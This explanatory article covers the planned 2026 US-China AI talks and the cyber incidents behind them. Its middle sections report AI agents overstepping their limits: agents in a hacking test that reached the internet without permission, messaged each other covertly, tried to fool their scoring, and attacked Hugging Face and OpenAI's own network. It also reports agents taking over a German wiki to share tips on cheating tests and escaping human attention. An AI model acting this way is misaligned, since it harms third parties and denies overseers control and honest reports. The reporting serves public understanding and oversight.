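# The US proposals for the September 2026 AI talks with China: joint monitoring of AI-directed cyberattacks and self-policing by AI labs

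## How the United States and China came to plan AI talks, 2024 to August 2026

On 4 September 2026, Reuters reported that the United States wanted to discuss with China cooperation on monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks, and had floated asking AI laboratories in both countries to "police themselves" and share information. The story, which The Jerusalem Post ran as *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*, cited one anonymous source for both proposals. Three weeks later, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington, and their governments announced a dialogue on AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. The official sentences from each side quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) mention neither joint monitoring nor self-policing.

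A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as Mythos, from the American company Anthropic, in 2026. An AI agent carries out a task over many steps with little human direction, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. In an AI-directed cyberattack, an AI system chooses and carries out much of the intrusion, whether or not a person set its goal. In July 2026, for example, agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the developer seeing how they use it. Many writers call such models "open-source". Nearly all of China's models are open-weight.

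### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The two governments had held official talks on AI once before. President Joe Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 that their officials should discuss the risks of advanced AI, and delegations met in Geneva in May 2024. According to the South China Morning Post's *US and China set for first high-level talks on artificial intelligence*, a US official said before the meeting that the two sides would compare how they defined "risk" and "safety" and explain what each was doing at home. The official also said the meeting would not produce a joint statement or promote technical collaboration.

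Tarun Chhabra of the White House's National Security Council and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology, led the American side. China sent officials from its foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania. There was no second round. The channel and Center's post both ended with the change of US administration, as the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* recounted in July 2026.

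American observers agree that the delegations came to Geneva for different conversations, but disagree about who was to blame. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) wrote that the United States brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while China brought foreign-policy specialists who wanted relief from export controls, the US rules that limit the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) give largely the same account in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. The Asia Society, however, argues that both governments relied on generalists from diplomatic and security offices, and that neither sent an institution with technical capacity and authority over frontier models. Either account is consistent with the job titles of Chhabra and Center,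 who both worked on technology policy but did not come from a body that tests models.

Ryan Hass, a former US official now at the Brookings Institution, blamed the failure on poor preparation, calling the meeting "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared" on the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026). That is perhaps too strong, since the two sides had discussed the agenda several times beforehand, though evidently without settling it. Which explanation is right matters for any later attempt, because better staffing would fix the problem that the Asia Society found but would do little about a delegation that had come to talk about chips.

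One understanding followed in November 2024, when Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". In July 2026 the Asia Society still counted this as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither side had to give up much for it. Each government already thought the restraint wise for its own reasons, and neither made its conduct depend on the other's. The diplomats negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. MacCarthy and Schonander recommend the understanding as a model for later ones on AI, but this approach may not apply widely. Only governments can decide to launch nuclear weapons, so a president can promise to keep that decision in human hands. Private companies build frontier models, and no leader can give the same kind of promise about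 what those models will do once thousands of customers are running them.

### The unofficial dialogues

There was no official channel after Geneva, but contact continued at a lower level. Diplomats call formal meetings between governments Track I. Track II talks are unofficial meetings between experts, many of them former officials. In Track 1.5 talks, serving officials join the experts informally.

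By mid-2026, Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing had kept up a Track II dialogue on AI and national security for seven years. R. David Edelman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a participant, said on the Brookings podcast that experts can look for places where the two countries' policies might overlap, and governments can use the results or walk away with "total deniability". Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft research executive, held separate exchanges with Tsinghua and large Chinese AI companies. Those covered the safety of frontier models, technical guardrails and strategic stability, according to Digital Watch's *US and China reportedly weigh AI risk talks ahead of leaders’ summit*, a summary of reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*.

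Prominent Chinese scientists, including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, had also signed joint statements with Western colleagues on red lines for AI development. But the Asia Society complains that US officials had not engaged seriously with this community, even when both were at the same international meetings. The people who knew each other best therefore had no power to commit either government to anything.

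### What Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing

Official interest returned in the spring of 2026. On 7 April Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that it would not release the model publicly. MacCarthy and Schonander call the announcement the turning point for the revival of official talks. By early May the two governments were considering putting AI on the agenda for Trump's coming visit to Beijing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was leading for the United States. China's vice finance minister, Liao Min, had taken part in discussions about setting up a channel, but the United States was still waiting for China to name a formal counterpart. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* notes that when asked about this on 7 May, the Chinese foreign ministry said only that it had no information available.

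Trump was in Beijing from 13 to 15 May. It is unclear what the two presidents agreed on AI, because the three statements about it do not match.

Treasury Secretary Bessent spoke first, in a television interview on 14 May that Lawder reported for Reuters. He said that the delegations were discussing guardrails and would set up a protocol of best practices to keep "non-state" bad actors, such as criminals and terrorists, from exploiting the most powerful models. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the summit then covered two new boards for trade and investment, 200 Boeing aircraft, beef, poultry and rare earths, but did not mention AI. China gave the only official confirmation on 19 May, when its Foreign Ministry spokesman said that the two heads of state had held constructive exchanges and "agreed to launch government-to-government dialogue on AI", according to the ministry's *Foreign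 Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on May 19, 2026*.

The firm result of the summit was an agreement to talk, which only one government announced. It came with no date, agenda or list of participants. Bessent's protocol appears in neither government's text. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) later described the dialogue as an idea that the leaders discussed in May but did not formalise, which seems a fair summary of at least the American position.

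### The July report

Bessent had also said in May that meetings could begin within four to eight weeks, but they did not. On 21 July Reuters reported, in a story carried by AsiaOne as *US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say* (2026), that the talks would take place in September, probably before Xi's planned visit to the United States on the 24th. Reuters cited five people familiar with the matter. Four of them said that Bessent would lead the American side, and three said that the agenda, the location and the other participants were still undecided. Neither government confirmed the plan. Asked about it on television the same day, Bessent instead complained that US officials were finding "watermarks" of American models in Chinese ones. The complaint concerns distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model.

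Analysts told Reuters that Beijing wanted to discuss Mythos, how Washington would control the release of future frontier models, and whether the United States would restrict Chinese open-weight models. One source added that China was looking for technical rather than political discussions with the Americans. Americans have usually described the Geneva talks the other way around, with Washington seeking a technical discussion and Beijing failing to engage in one.

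Each side also attributed the other's interest in talks to its own strength in AI. Bessent said in May that China wanted to discuss guardrails because the United States was ahead in AI. In July Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had called for talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand, Asia Times reported, citing the AI partnerships China had just formed with 28 countries. Neither claim is evidence of the other side's motive, but both suggest that the governments expected to have to justify the talks at home.

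### Why the Treasury led, and who held the expertise

The Treasury, as a finance ministry, is an odd choice to lead talks on AI risk, and the Asia Society gives two reasons for it. Trump had put Bessent in charge of trade negotiations with China, and the AI dialogue grew out of them. Bessent also had a long-standing personal interest in AI and had warned that attackers could use it against American banks on a large scale. But the Treasury has never had a major role in AI within the US government, and Bessent's small staff would have to coordinate many agencies that wanted to take part.

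This stems from what the Asia Society calls the expertise-authority gap. In both countries, the people who know how to test a frontier model and the people with the authority to give orders are mostly different people. The table lists the main bodies as the Asia Society describes them.

| Body | What it brings | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| **United States** | | |
| Treasury | Closeness to the president; the lead in trade talks with China | A record of work on AI; enough staff |
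| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department | The government's largest pool of expertise in testing frontier models | Any power over their release |
| National Security Agency | Classified cyber and AI expertise; bureaucratic weight | An obvious place in early diplomatic talks, being an intelligence agency |
| Office of the National Cyber Director | Coordination of cyber policy | A remit beyond cybersecurity |
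| National Nuclear Security Administration | Classified tests of Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks since April 2024 | A remit beyond weapons risks |
| **China** | | |
| Cyberspace Administration | Clearance of generative AI services; control of online content and data | Specialised capacity to evaluate frontier risks |
| National Development and Reform Commission | Economic planning and a growing role in AI policy | Technical staff; a focus on model safety |
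| Ministries of Public Security and State Security | Cyber enforcement and intelligence | A visible role in diplomacy |
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | The seat in international AI talks | The technical capacity, rank and budget to direct other agencies |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | Links between leading institutes, several of which test models | Government status; testing of its own |

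OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI voluntarily let CAISI examine their advanced models, but it can only make recommendations. Its political standing was also weak. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked for Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told the centre to pause publication of its evaluations. An executive order of 2 June set up a classified process, led by the security agencies with CAISI's help, to measure the hacking abilities of new models. The order also encourages but does not require developers to give the government up to 30 days' access before release.

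China's problem is different. Its cyberspace regulator can keep a chatbot off the market, which no American agency can do, but no Chinese body has a clear mandate to judge what an attacker could do with a frontier model. China's nearest counterpart to CAISI is an association of universities and laboratories. The officials whom Americans meet also might not control the relevant agencies. Vice Premier He Lifeng, who handles trade talks with Washington, was a natural counterpart for Bessent, but authority over AI in China is spread across several senior leaders. There were also rumours that Beijing might send Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, who would have had considerable authority but little or no technical knowledge.

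The Asia Society concludes that an endorsement from two presidents, without institutions to support it, produces "a channel, not a process". It treats mistrust and rivalry as fundamental, and bureaucracy as only part of the explanation. The argument is most persuasive about what happens after a successful meeting, when someone has to define a threshold or investigate an incident and no office on either side has both the skill and the mandate to do it.

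### Advice on the agenda

Between May and July, several American specialists published advice on what the talks should cover. Nearly all wanted a narrow agenda, but they meant different things by "narrow".

Singer wanted the two sides to begin with methods for testing models for extreme risks. They could compare, for instance, how to organise "red teams", groups that deliberately try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the fault. Singer also said that neither side should reveal the prompts it uses to extract sensitive data from models, or specialist knowledge in fields such as biology, and that Washington should refuse any trade of "chips for safety", in which it would ease export controls in return for Chinese safety commitments.

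MacCarthy and Schonander went further in the same direction, proposing regular exchanges between specialists from each government instead of a negotiation. The specialists would share what they had learned about a few technical problems: hacking, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could bring down critical infrastructure. Neither side would make its own precautions conditional on the other's. They would not discuss export controls, China's policy on open models or Chinese access to American models.

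Others thought this too timid. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, proposed a crisis-management mechanism with agreed red lines on issues such as AI-enabled cyber operations and model theft. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wanted agreements that would place some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on America's, while keeping export controls out of the talks and tightening them separately. MacCarthy and Schonander replied that both plans assumed a trust that did not yet exist. By late July, Triolo himself forecast only that the first meeting might settle basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model.

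Supporters of the narrowest version do not fully address one problem with it. Bessent's stated aim in May was to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors. Anyone can download an open-weight model and modify it without the developer's knowledge. If the talks exclude China's openness, they also exclude the most direct route by which a criminal group might obtain a powerful Chinese model. MacCarthy and Schonander would let experts work together on making open models safer, but they concede that this is an unsolved technical problem. They do have a point that Beijing would see pressure on its open models as an attempt to hold back its industry in the name of safety.

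A more basic argument for talks applied whatever the agenda. Jeannette Chu, a former US export control official in Beijing, said in July that dialogue is how Americans "get visibility into where China is going" (quoted in Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). She added that a country that cuts itself off cannot understand its rival's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them. Her remarks would have given any Chinese official who read them good reason to say little in the talks.

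Almost every list of proposed topics included cyberattacks, and Hass thought AI's power to amplify them was among the issues that most concerned both governments at the time. The Asia Society named cybersecurity among the risks that both sides already recognised, but warned that Chinese operations against American critical infrastructure had made the subject unusually sensitive. It suggested that weapons risks might be an easier place to start, since neither government wants third parties to get help with weapons from an AI model.

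## Rogue agents and hacking-capable models: why cyberattacks led the agenda

By the time Reuters reported the American proposals in September 2026, cyberattacks had become hard to leave off the agenda. Chinese companies had announced rivals to Mythos, the model Anthropic withheld in April, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without being told to.

### Mythos and its restricted release

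A zero-day vulnerability is a flaw that a program's developers do not know about, so no fix exists when an attacker first uses it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview, the version the company announced in April, had found thousands of zero-days in a few weeks. These included flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and many were critical. The model found nearly all of them without human guidance. It also wrote many exploits, the code that turns a flaw into a working attack.

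Anthropic described three of the finds. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. A 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. In the kernel of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, Mythos combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

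The total is Anthropic's own count, and the company had a commercial interest in it. The three examples are firmer evidence because the software's maintainers have since fixed all of those flaws. Other companies soon had hacking-capable models too. By July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had found that models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could increasingly sustain long, multi-step hacking operations.

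Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers could exploit them. Anthropic later added more partners, many of them vendors whose code other organisations and governments rely on. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. On 6 October, after the Washington summit, the company opened three tiers of access to security professionals who pass its checks.

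Restricting access gives defenders a head start only until someone else has an equally capable model. Anthropic's chief executive suggested that Chinese developers or open models could match Mythos within six to twelve months, according to SecurityWeek, and researchers at the security firm Wiz thought the same.

### The Chinese models

The most explicit Chinese claim came from 360 Security Technology, one of China's largest cybersecurity companies. On 24 June it announced what it called a domestic answer to Mythos, according to AsiaOne's *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It described the American model as a strategic capability that China could not do without. The company's two products are Tulongfeng, which looks for vulnerabilities, and Yitianzhen, which automates defence. TechRadar's *Chinese cybersecurity company 360 unveils “China's version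 of Mythos”* reported that the company's founder, Zhou Hongyi, said Tulongfeng had found 3,432 flaws and the Chinese government had confirmed 105 of them (about 3%). The rest may still be genuine. Zhou also conceded that American models were 20 to 30% more capable.

The evidence for a model from another company, Zhipu AI, was better because it came from outsiders instead of a founder. *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026), drawing on *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that security researchers rated Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June, as equal to Mythos in some kinds of bug-finding but behind the American companies' models in other areas. GLM-5.2 is also open-weight, so Zhipu cannot choose who uses it the way Anthropic did with Mythos.

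Its successor, GLM-5.3, came nearer still to Mythos Preview at writing exploits, in tests that Anthropic published at the end of September (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*). The testers also found its safeguards weak (Ahmed, 2026, *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*). Anthropic competes with Zhipu and favours restricted access, so it had reason to publicise such a result. But if the result is right, an open model had nearly caught up in just under six months, at the early end of the chief executive's forecast. The tests came too late to influence the September proposals. In the Reuters story of 4 September, Chen reported that Washington was worried about a *future* Chinese model at the level of Mythos.

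Part of that worry was about Chinese law, which requires security researchers to disclose the vulnerabilities they find to state security agencies. The agencies can then use them for intrusions. The analyst Eugenio Benincasa argued in April, in comments published by Insurance Journal (2026), that better flaw-finding could lead more directly to offensive use in China because security firms there work so closely with the state. On this view, a product like Tulongfeng matters even if it is weaker than Mythos, because the state may learn of the flaws it finds before anyone fixes them.

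### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of its infrastructure over a weekend. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but that the company had found no sign of tampering with the public models on its site. Hugging Face had told the police and did not know whose model was responsible. Five days later, in *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that the agents ran on its own models and that it had been testing how well they could hack.

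The trouble had begun two months earlier, in May, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). During training, agents that were supposed to work separately started leaving messages for one another, and some reached the internet without permission. One team at OpenAI noticed some of this late that month, but the people who later had to respond did not know how significant it was. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI rebuilt the service, incidentally erasing the messages, and resumed its cybersecurity tests, but by 8 July the agents had a new message board.

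In the test, called ExploitGym, a model must attack a piece of software and retrieve a hidden item of data as proof of success. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some tasks turned out to be impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents looked for ways to cheat instead of giving up.

Researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, estimated in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had been in contact and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July. Some recognised that the attack was outside their task but took part anyway. Most activity on the board had died down by the end of 13 July, but from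 then until 19 July agents also attacked OpenAI's internal network and gained full control of a research cluster.

OpenAI at first thought the agents were looking for the test's solutions. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it. They had misunderstood the scoring, and OpenAI later found that their efforts had not improved their scores. This suggests that their competence was limited, but they were still dangerous, since they did real damage in the attempt.

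Hugging Face detected the break-in within days. OpenAI's security team received an alert on 19 July, eight days after the attack began, and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI took nearly ten weeks from the first unauthorised messages in May to understand what its agents were doing. It called the incident a "warning shot" and said that highly capable agents could now take dangerous actions "that no human directed".

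METR's investigation is the best outside evidence about the agents' behaviour, but its scope was narrow. Three researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises and concentrated on the week of 7 to 13 July. They did not examine the later attack on OpenAI's own network or the company's handling of the affair. OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report, although METR said that the report noted any removal important to its conclusions. The researchers had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. They also found small falsified passages in roughly 7% of the agents' transcripts that they checked. David Krueger of the University of Montreal objected that outside researchers have access only at OpenAI's discretion, and so have a reason to stay on good terms with it.

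Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the material consisted of real attack commands. It then used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, which it ran on its own computers. This complicates any division of models into safe American ones and dangerous Chinese ones.

Companies other than OpenAI also had misbehaving agents. Anthropic had reported agents that broke out of test environments to cheat, and METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. None of the incidents summarised in that article was close in scale to the attack on Hugging Face.

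### The German website

On 4 September, the same day as its story about the talks, Reuters also reported that OpenAI agents had taken over DseWiki, a German site for programmers that anyone can edit (Seetharaman and Satter, *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*). From May, they used it to exchange tips on cheating in tests and escaping human attention. When a moderator began deleting their pages in June, the agents made backups.

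Researchers connected with the safety non-profit Nightingale found the activity in late August. They counted more than 15,000 edits by agents on a wiki that had received about 20 in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). About half the accounts had names suggesting a link to OpenAI. The company confirmed the incident the day after the Reuters story. Reuters's sources said OpenAI officials had known for weeks, and described internal resistance to a wider investigation. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged one.

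It is debatable whether this was a cyberattack. Most of the agents' edits used the site as its owners had set it up, though for a purpose nobody intended. The researchers also found attempts to tamper with the site itself, which Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London considered attempted hacking. OpenAI disagreed. Olejnik also suggested that such behaviour might occur outside security tests, in which developers ask models to attack systems. If so, monitoring only those tests would miss part of the problem.

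The episode also showed how much the public depended on OpenAI for information. According to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI argued that the industry had no standard for disclosing such incidents and promised to publish its own framework. No American law required it to tell anyone. The European Union requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, and the European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received a report about the wiki, but would not say when. Two days later, researchers were pointing to further sites, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*.

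### The accusation against Moonshot AI

Washington also had its own complaint to bring to the talks. On 22 July, the day after Bessent's remark about "watermarks", the White House's chief technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused the Beijing company Moonshot AI of large-scale distillation of Claude Fable 5. He said Moonshot had used Fable's outputs to help build Kimi K3, released six days earlier. In *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, Chow (2026) described Fable as Anthropic's most powerful model.

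The administration published no proof. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers pointed this out at once and that some credited K3's performance to technical innovations. Moonshot likewise attributed its progress to its own architecture.

Imran Khalid, a commentator sympathetic to the Chinese position, based his argument on timing in *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* (2026), noting that Anthropic restored global access to Fable on 1 July and Moonshot released K3 on 16 July. Braden Hancock of the Laude Institute, a research organisation, thought fifteen days was not enough time to collect Fable's outputs and train on them. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI argued that distillation matters less each year, since every laboratory would already be at the frontier if copying were enough.

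The timing makes it very unlikely that Moonshot built K3 from scratch on Fable's outputs, but Moonshot could still have used some of them. Anthropic restored access on 1 July, which implies that some people had used Fable before then, and a developer can add another model's outputs late in training. Still, since Kratsios made the accusation, the administration had the burden of supporting it.

Even if the accusation were true, its connection with cyberattacks would be indirect. It concerned the publicly available Fable, not the restricted Mythos Preview. Distillation could help a rival catch up in general ability, including hacking, without copying the original's safeguards. But distillation has nothing to do with agents that act on their own, and Khalid pointed out that no Chinese model or laboratory was involved at Hugging Face or on the German wiki.

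### An attack nobody ordered, and a rival's weapon

These events gave officials reason to fear that agents might attack without orders and that a rival state might deliberately attack with a capable model. Both fears appear in the Reuters story. Chen described the OpenAI incidents alongside the American proposals but quoted nobody who said the incidents had prompted the proposals, and concern about Mythos had revived the talks well before July.

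No government gains from an attack that nobody ordered, which makes such attacks the easier subject for cooperation. Quick notification would help most. For five days after Hugging Face disclosed its breach, the public did not know whose agents had broken in. If the victim had been a Chinese bank, Beijing would have had to consider whether Washington was responsible, and an early message from the agents' developer or the US government might have prevented retaliation. The message would have to be credible, because a government that had ordered an attack could also blame it on rogue agents. The recipient would therefore want to see the developer's records, and METR's findings suggest that even those need checking.

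Limiting who can use a model would not have prevented the July attack, because the main model was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release and no customer was involved. The voluntary pre-release reviews in the June executive order would also come too late for a model that misbehaves while its developer is still training or testing it. Such cases call for better containment and monitoring inside the laboratory.

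A rival's deliberate use of a model is a different problem, because the government using it wants the capability. According to a TechCrunch report that Khalid cites, in June the US National Security Agency was preparing Mythos for offensive operations, with about half a dozen Anthropic engineers working at the agency. Neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to ask its labs to remove a capability that its own intelligence services intend to use. Sharing details of attacks is also riskier here, because it can show the other side which of its methods the defenders have detected. Khalid proposes agreeing on conduct instead, beginning with which civilian infrastructure should be off limits. Each side would keep its capabilities, but compliance would be hard to verify.

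Fixing software flaws helps against both rogue agents and foreign spies. But repairs are slow, and a country that reports a flaw so it can be fixed gives up the chance to exploit it.

Monitoring by AI companies can also catch some deliberate attacks. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a suspected Chinese state-linked group had used its Claude model to automate an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. Anthropic caught the operation because the group was using Claude through its commercial service. If the attackers had run an open-weight model on their own computers, the model's developer could not have monitored what they did with it.

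## What Reuters and Nikkei reported in early September 2026

Before the talks, nearly everything the public knew about the two US proposals came from one sentence in a Reuters story, which Reuters attributed to one anonymous source. In that story, *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, Chen (2026) reported from Beijing on 4 September that the two governments were preparing a mid-September dialogue on AI safety, which would be their first official meeting devoted only to AI since Trump returned to office. Two days later, Nikkei Asia reported that Washington would raise AI-directed cyberattacks when Trump met Xi.

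### Who told Reuters what

Chen relied on two people who had heard briefings on the planning, and on a third for one claim about Beijing's attitude.

| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| The two sides plan to talk in mid-September, with Bessent leading for the United States | Both sources |
| Washington wants to discuss cooperation on monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks | One source |
| Washington has floated asking American and Chinese labs to "police themselves" and share information to prevent attacks | The same source |
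| Washington worries about a future Chinese model with hacking abilities like those of Mythos | Apparently the same source |
| Washington wants to raise distillation | Apparently the same source |
| Vice Premier He Lifeng may lead for China, or perhaps Ding Xuexiang | The other source |
| Kratsios and China's science minister may attend | The other source |
| Beijing sees the talks as a major result of the leaders' summit | Both sources and a third person |
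| The agenda and the participants may still change | Both sources |

One person described what Washington wanted and another described who might attend, but Chen did not report that either had confirmed the other's account. A person briefed on a plan may not have helped make it. Chen also did not say whether the source for the proposals was American or Chinese. An American might have been promoting an offer, while a Chinese source might have been relaying an impression of what the US intended.

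In its July report on the talks, Reuters cited four sources for Bessent's role alone. The September story was more detailed, but what it said about the proposals had much less support.

Bessent's public remarks make the reported proposals believable. In the May interview quoted in Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, he promised a protocol on best practices and stressed that everything the American companies had done with the government was voluntary. Asking labs to police themselves would extend that approach to Chinese companies. It also fits what Washington was telling other governments. In the week of the Reuters story, the United States urged the G20 countries not to write rules for AI, and China signed the resulting Carolina Principles. The monitoring idea has less precedent in Bessent's remarks, since his stated aim in May was to keep powerful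 models away from non-state actors, which is a different task from watching for attacks.

### How far the wording goes

Monitoring was only something Washington "wants to discuss", but it had already "floated" the request that AI labs police themselves. Chen did not say to whom. Chinese officials may have heard the request from American officials, or only through Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who, Chen reported, was sounding out Chinese counterparts on the American proposals.

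In Chen's sentence, the labs would share information, although a reader could easily take this for an exchange between governments. Chen also writes of "AI-directed" attacks when describing the monitoring and "AI-linked" attacks when describing the labs. If Chen's source intended the difference, the labs would be sharing information about a much larger class of attacks, including those in which a human hacker merely gets a chatbot to write some code. More likely, Chen varied the wording for style.

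In Chen's paraphrase, the source also did not propose that the two countries monitor anything jointly. The reference to joint monitoring came from Samm Sacks of New America, an American think tank, who told Reuters that a channel to share observations and "jointly monitor AI safety incidents" would be an important starting point. Cooperation could mean only that each government watches its own networks and tells the other what it finds.

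Other outlets' summaries made the proposals sound firmer. Sing Tao Daily's *路透社：美中九月中旬將舉行人工智能安全會談* (2026) said the talks would focus on monitoring AI cyberattacks and preventing the theft of technology. A Chinese-language article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, *中美拟9月中旬举行首次AI安全高层会谈* (2026), went further, saying that Washington hoped to explore a "mechanism" for joint monitoring and had put forward an "initiative" on self-regulation and information sharing. Chen used neither term for the proposals, and Sputnik's Chinese readers would have thought the American plan more developed than Chen's source had described it.

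### Three official replies

The Reuters story circulated in at least three versions, each with a different American reply about the meeting. In the version on the Indian news site ThePrint, a Treasury spokesperson said the two sides "may meet in October" about AI, and the White House declined to comment. Another version of Chen's text omits the October remark; in it, a Treasury spokesperson said instead that no meeting was planned. The Jerusalem Post's version doesn't mention the Treasury, and in it a White House official said, "There is currently no planned AI-related meeting in ..."

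Reuters probably issued them in this order too. The story was out by 11:08 a.m. Pacific time on 4 September, when Sing Tao Daily published its summary. The Jerusalem Post's copy is marked 02:38 on 5 September, which is five and a half hours later if that is Israeli time. Further down, that copy still contains the old line that the White House declined to comment, so an editor evidently added the denial to an existing text. Reuters' *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026), in the copy India's Deccan Chronicle ran on 7 September, still included the denial.

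The order of the two Treasury replies is less certain because it has to be inferred from small edits. The text with the October remark calls Ding China's "number seven official" and puts the Treasury's reply about halfway down. The other two call him the "No. 7 official" and put the Treasury's reply in the third paragraph. The simplest explanation is that the October text came first and that Reuters made both changes when it replaced the remark. Sputnik published the Treasury's denial nearly two hours after the time on The Jerusalem Post's copy, but its writer could easily have used an older text.

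The replies differ in how much they deny. The October remark confirms that the two governments were considering a meeting on AI and contradicts only the date. The Treasury's later statement is the broadest denial. The White House official ruled out only a mid-September meeting, and only as things "currently" stood. No American official disputes, in any of the versions, that Washington wanted to discuss monitoring or had floated self-policing, so the denials are not a rejection of what Chen's source said about the agenda. But the lack of a denial on those points is weak support for the proposals, because press officers who want to avoid a subject often answer a narrower question.

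No official confirmed the proposals. Reuters contacted four American offices and five Chinese ones, including the foreign ministry and the cyberspace regulator. Only the Treasury and the White House had replied when the story appeared.

On 21 September, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that the two countries' teams had discussed AI during their economic and trade consultations. Chen's sources were therefore off by only a few days. They seem to have been wrong, or out of date, about a separate meeting devoted to AI, and the American denials appear more accurate on that point.

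The Jerusalem Post's text, like the earlier versions, wrongly dates Kratsios's accusation against Moonshot AI to June. He made it on 22 July. The error does not affect the proposals, but it suggests that Reuters updated the official replies without rechecking the whole story.

### The expected delegations

Bessent was the only participant both sources named. Chen's second source thought Kratsios might join the American side and Yin Hejun, China's minister of science and technology, the Chinese side. Chen could not establish where the talks would take place or who else would attend.

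He Lifeng was the conventional choice to lead the Chinese side, as Bessent's counterpart in protocol and in the trade talks. The alternative, Ding Xuexiang, belongs to the seven-man Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's highest body, and coordinates policy on technology, AI and semiconductors. Under He, AI would probably have become another item for each side to bargain with in a trade negotiation. Ding had more authority over the ministries that would have to carry out any monitoring, and as a confidant of Xi could presumably have got an answer from him.

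Neither of Chen's sources mentioned anyone whose job is to test AI models. The Asia Society had listed nine American agencies and offices that could contribute on frontier AI. The two likely American participants came from the Treasury and the White House's science and technology office, neither of which runs the government's tests of frontier models. That would have mattered little at a first meeting about principles, but a good deal if the Chinese side had asked how the monitoring was supposed to work.

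Kratsios had already met Yin that week on the sidelines of a G20 summit on innovation in North Carolina, and called the meeting "great". Bessent, who had been at a G20 finance meeting, described his own exchanges with Chinese officials on AI as "limited". He may have been playing them down. But if the description was accurate, he had not yet discussed AI with them in much depth, even though he was due to lead the talks within a fortnight. That would fit the sources' warning that the agenda was in flux.

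### Nikkei's account of the summit

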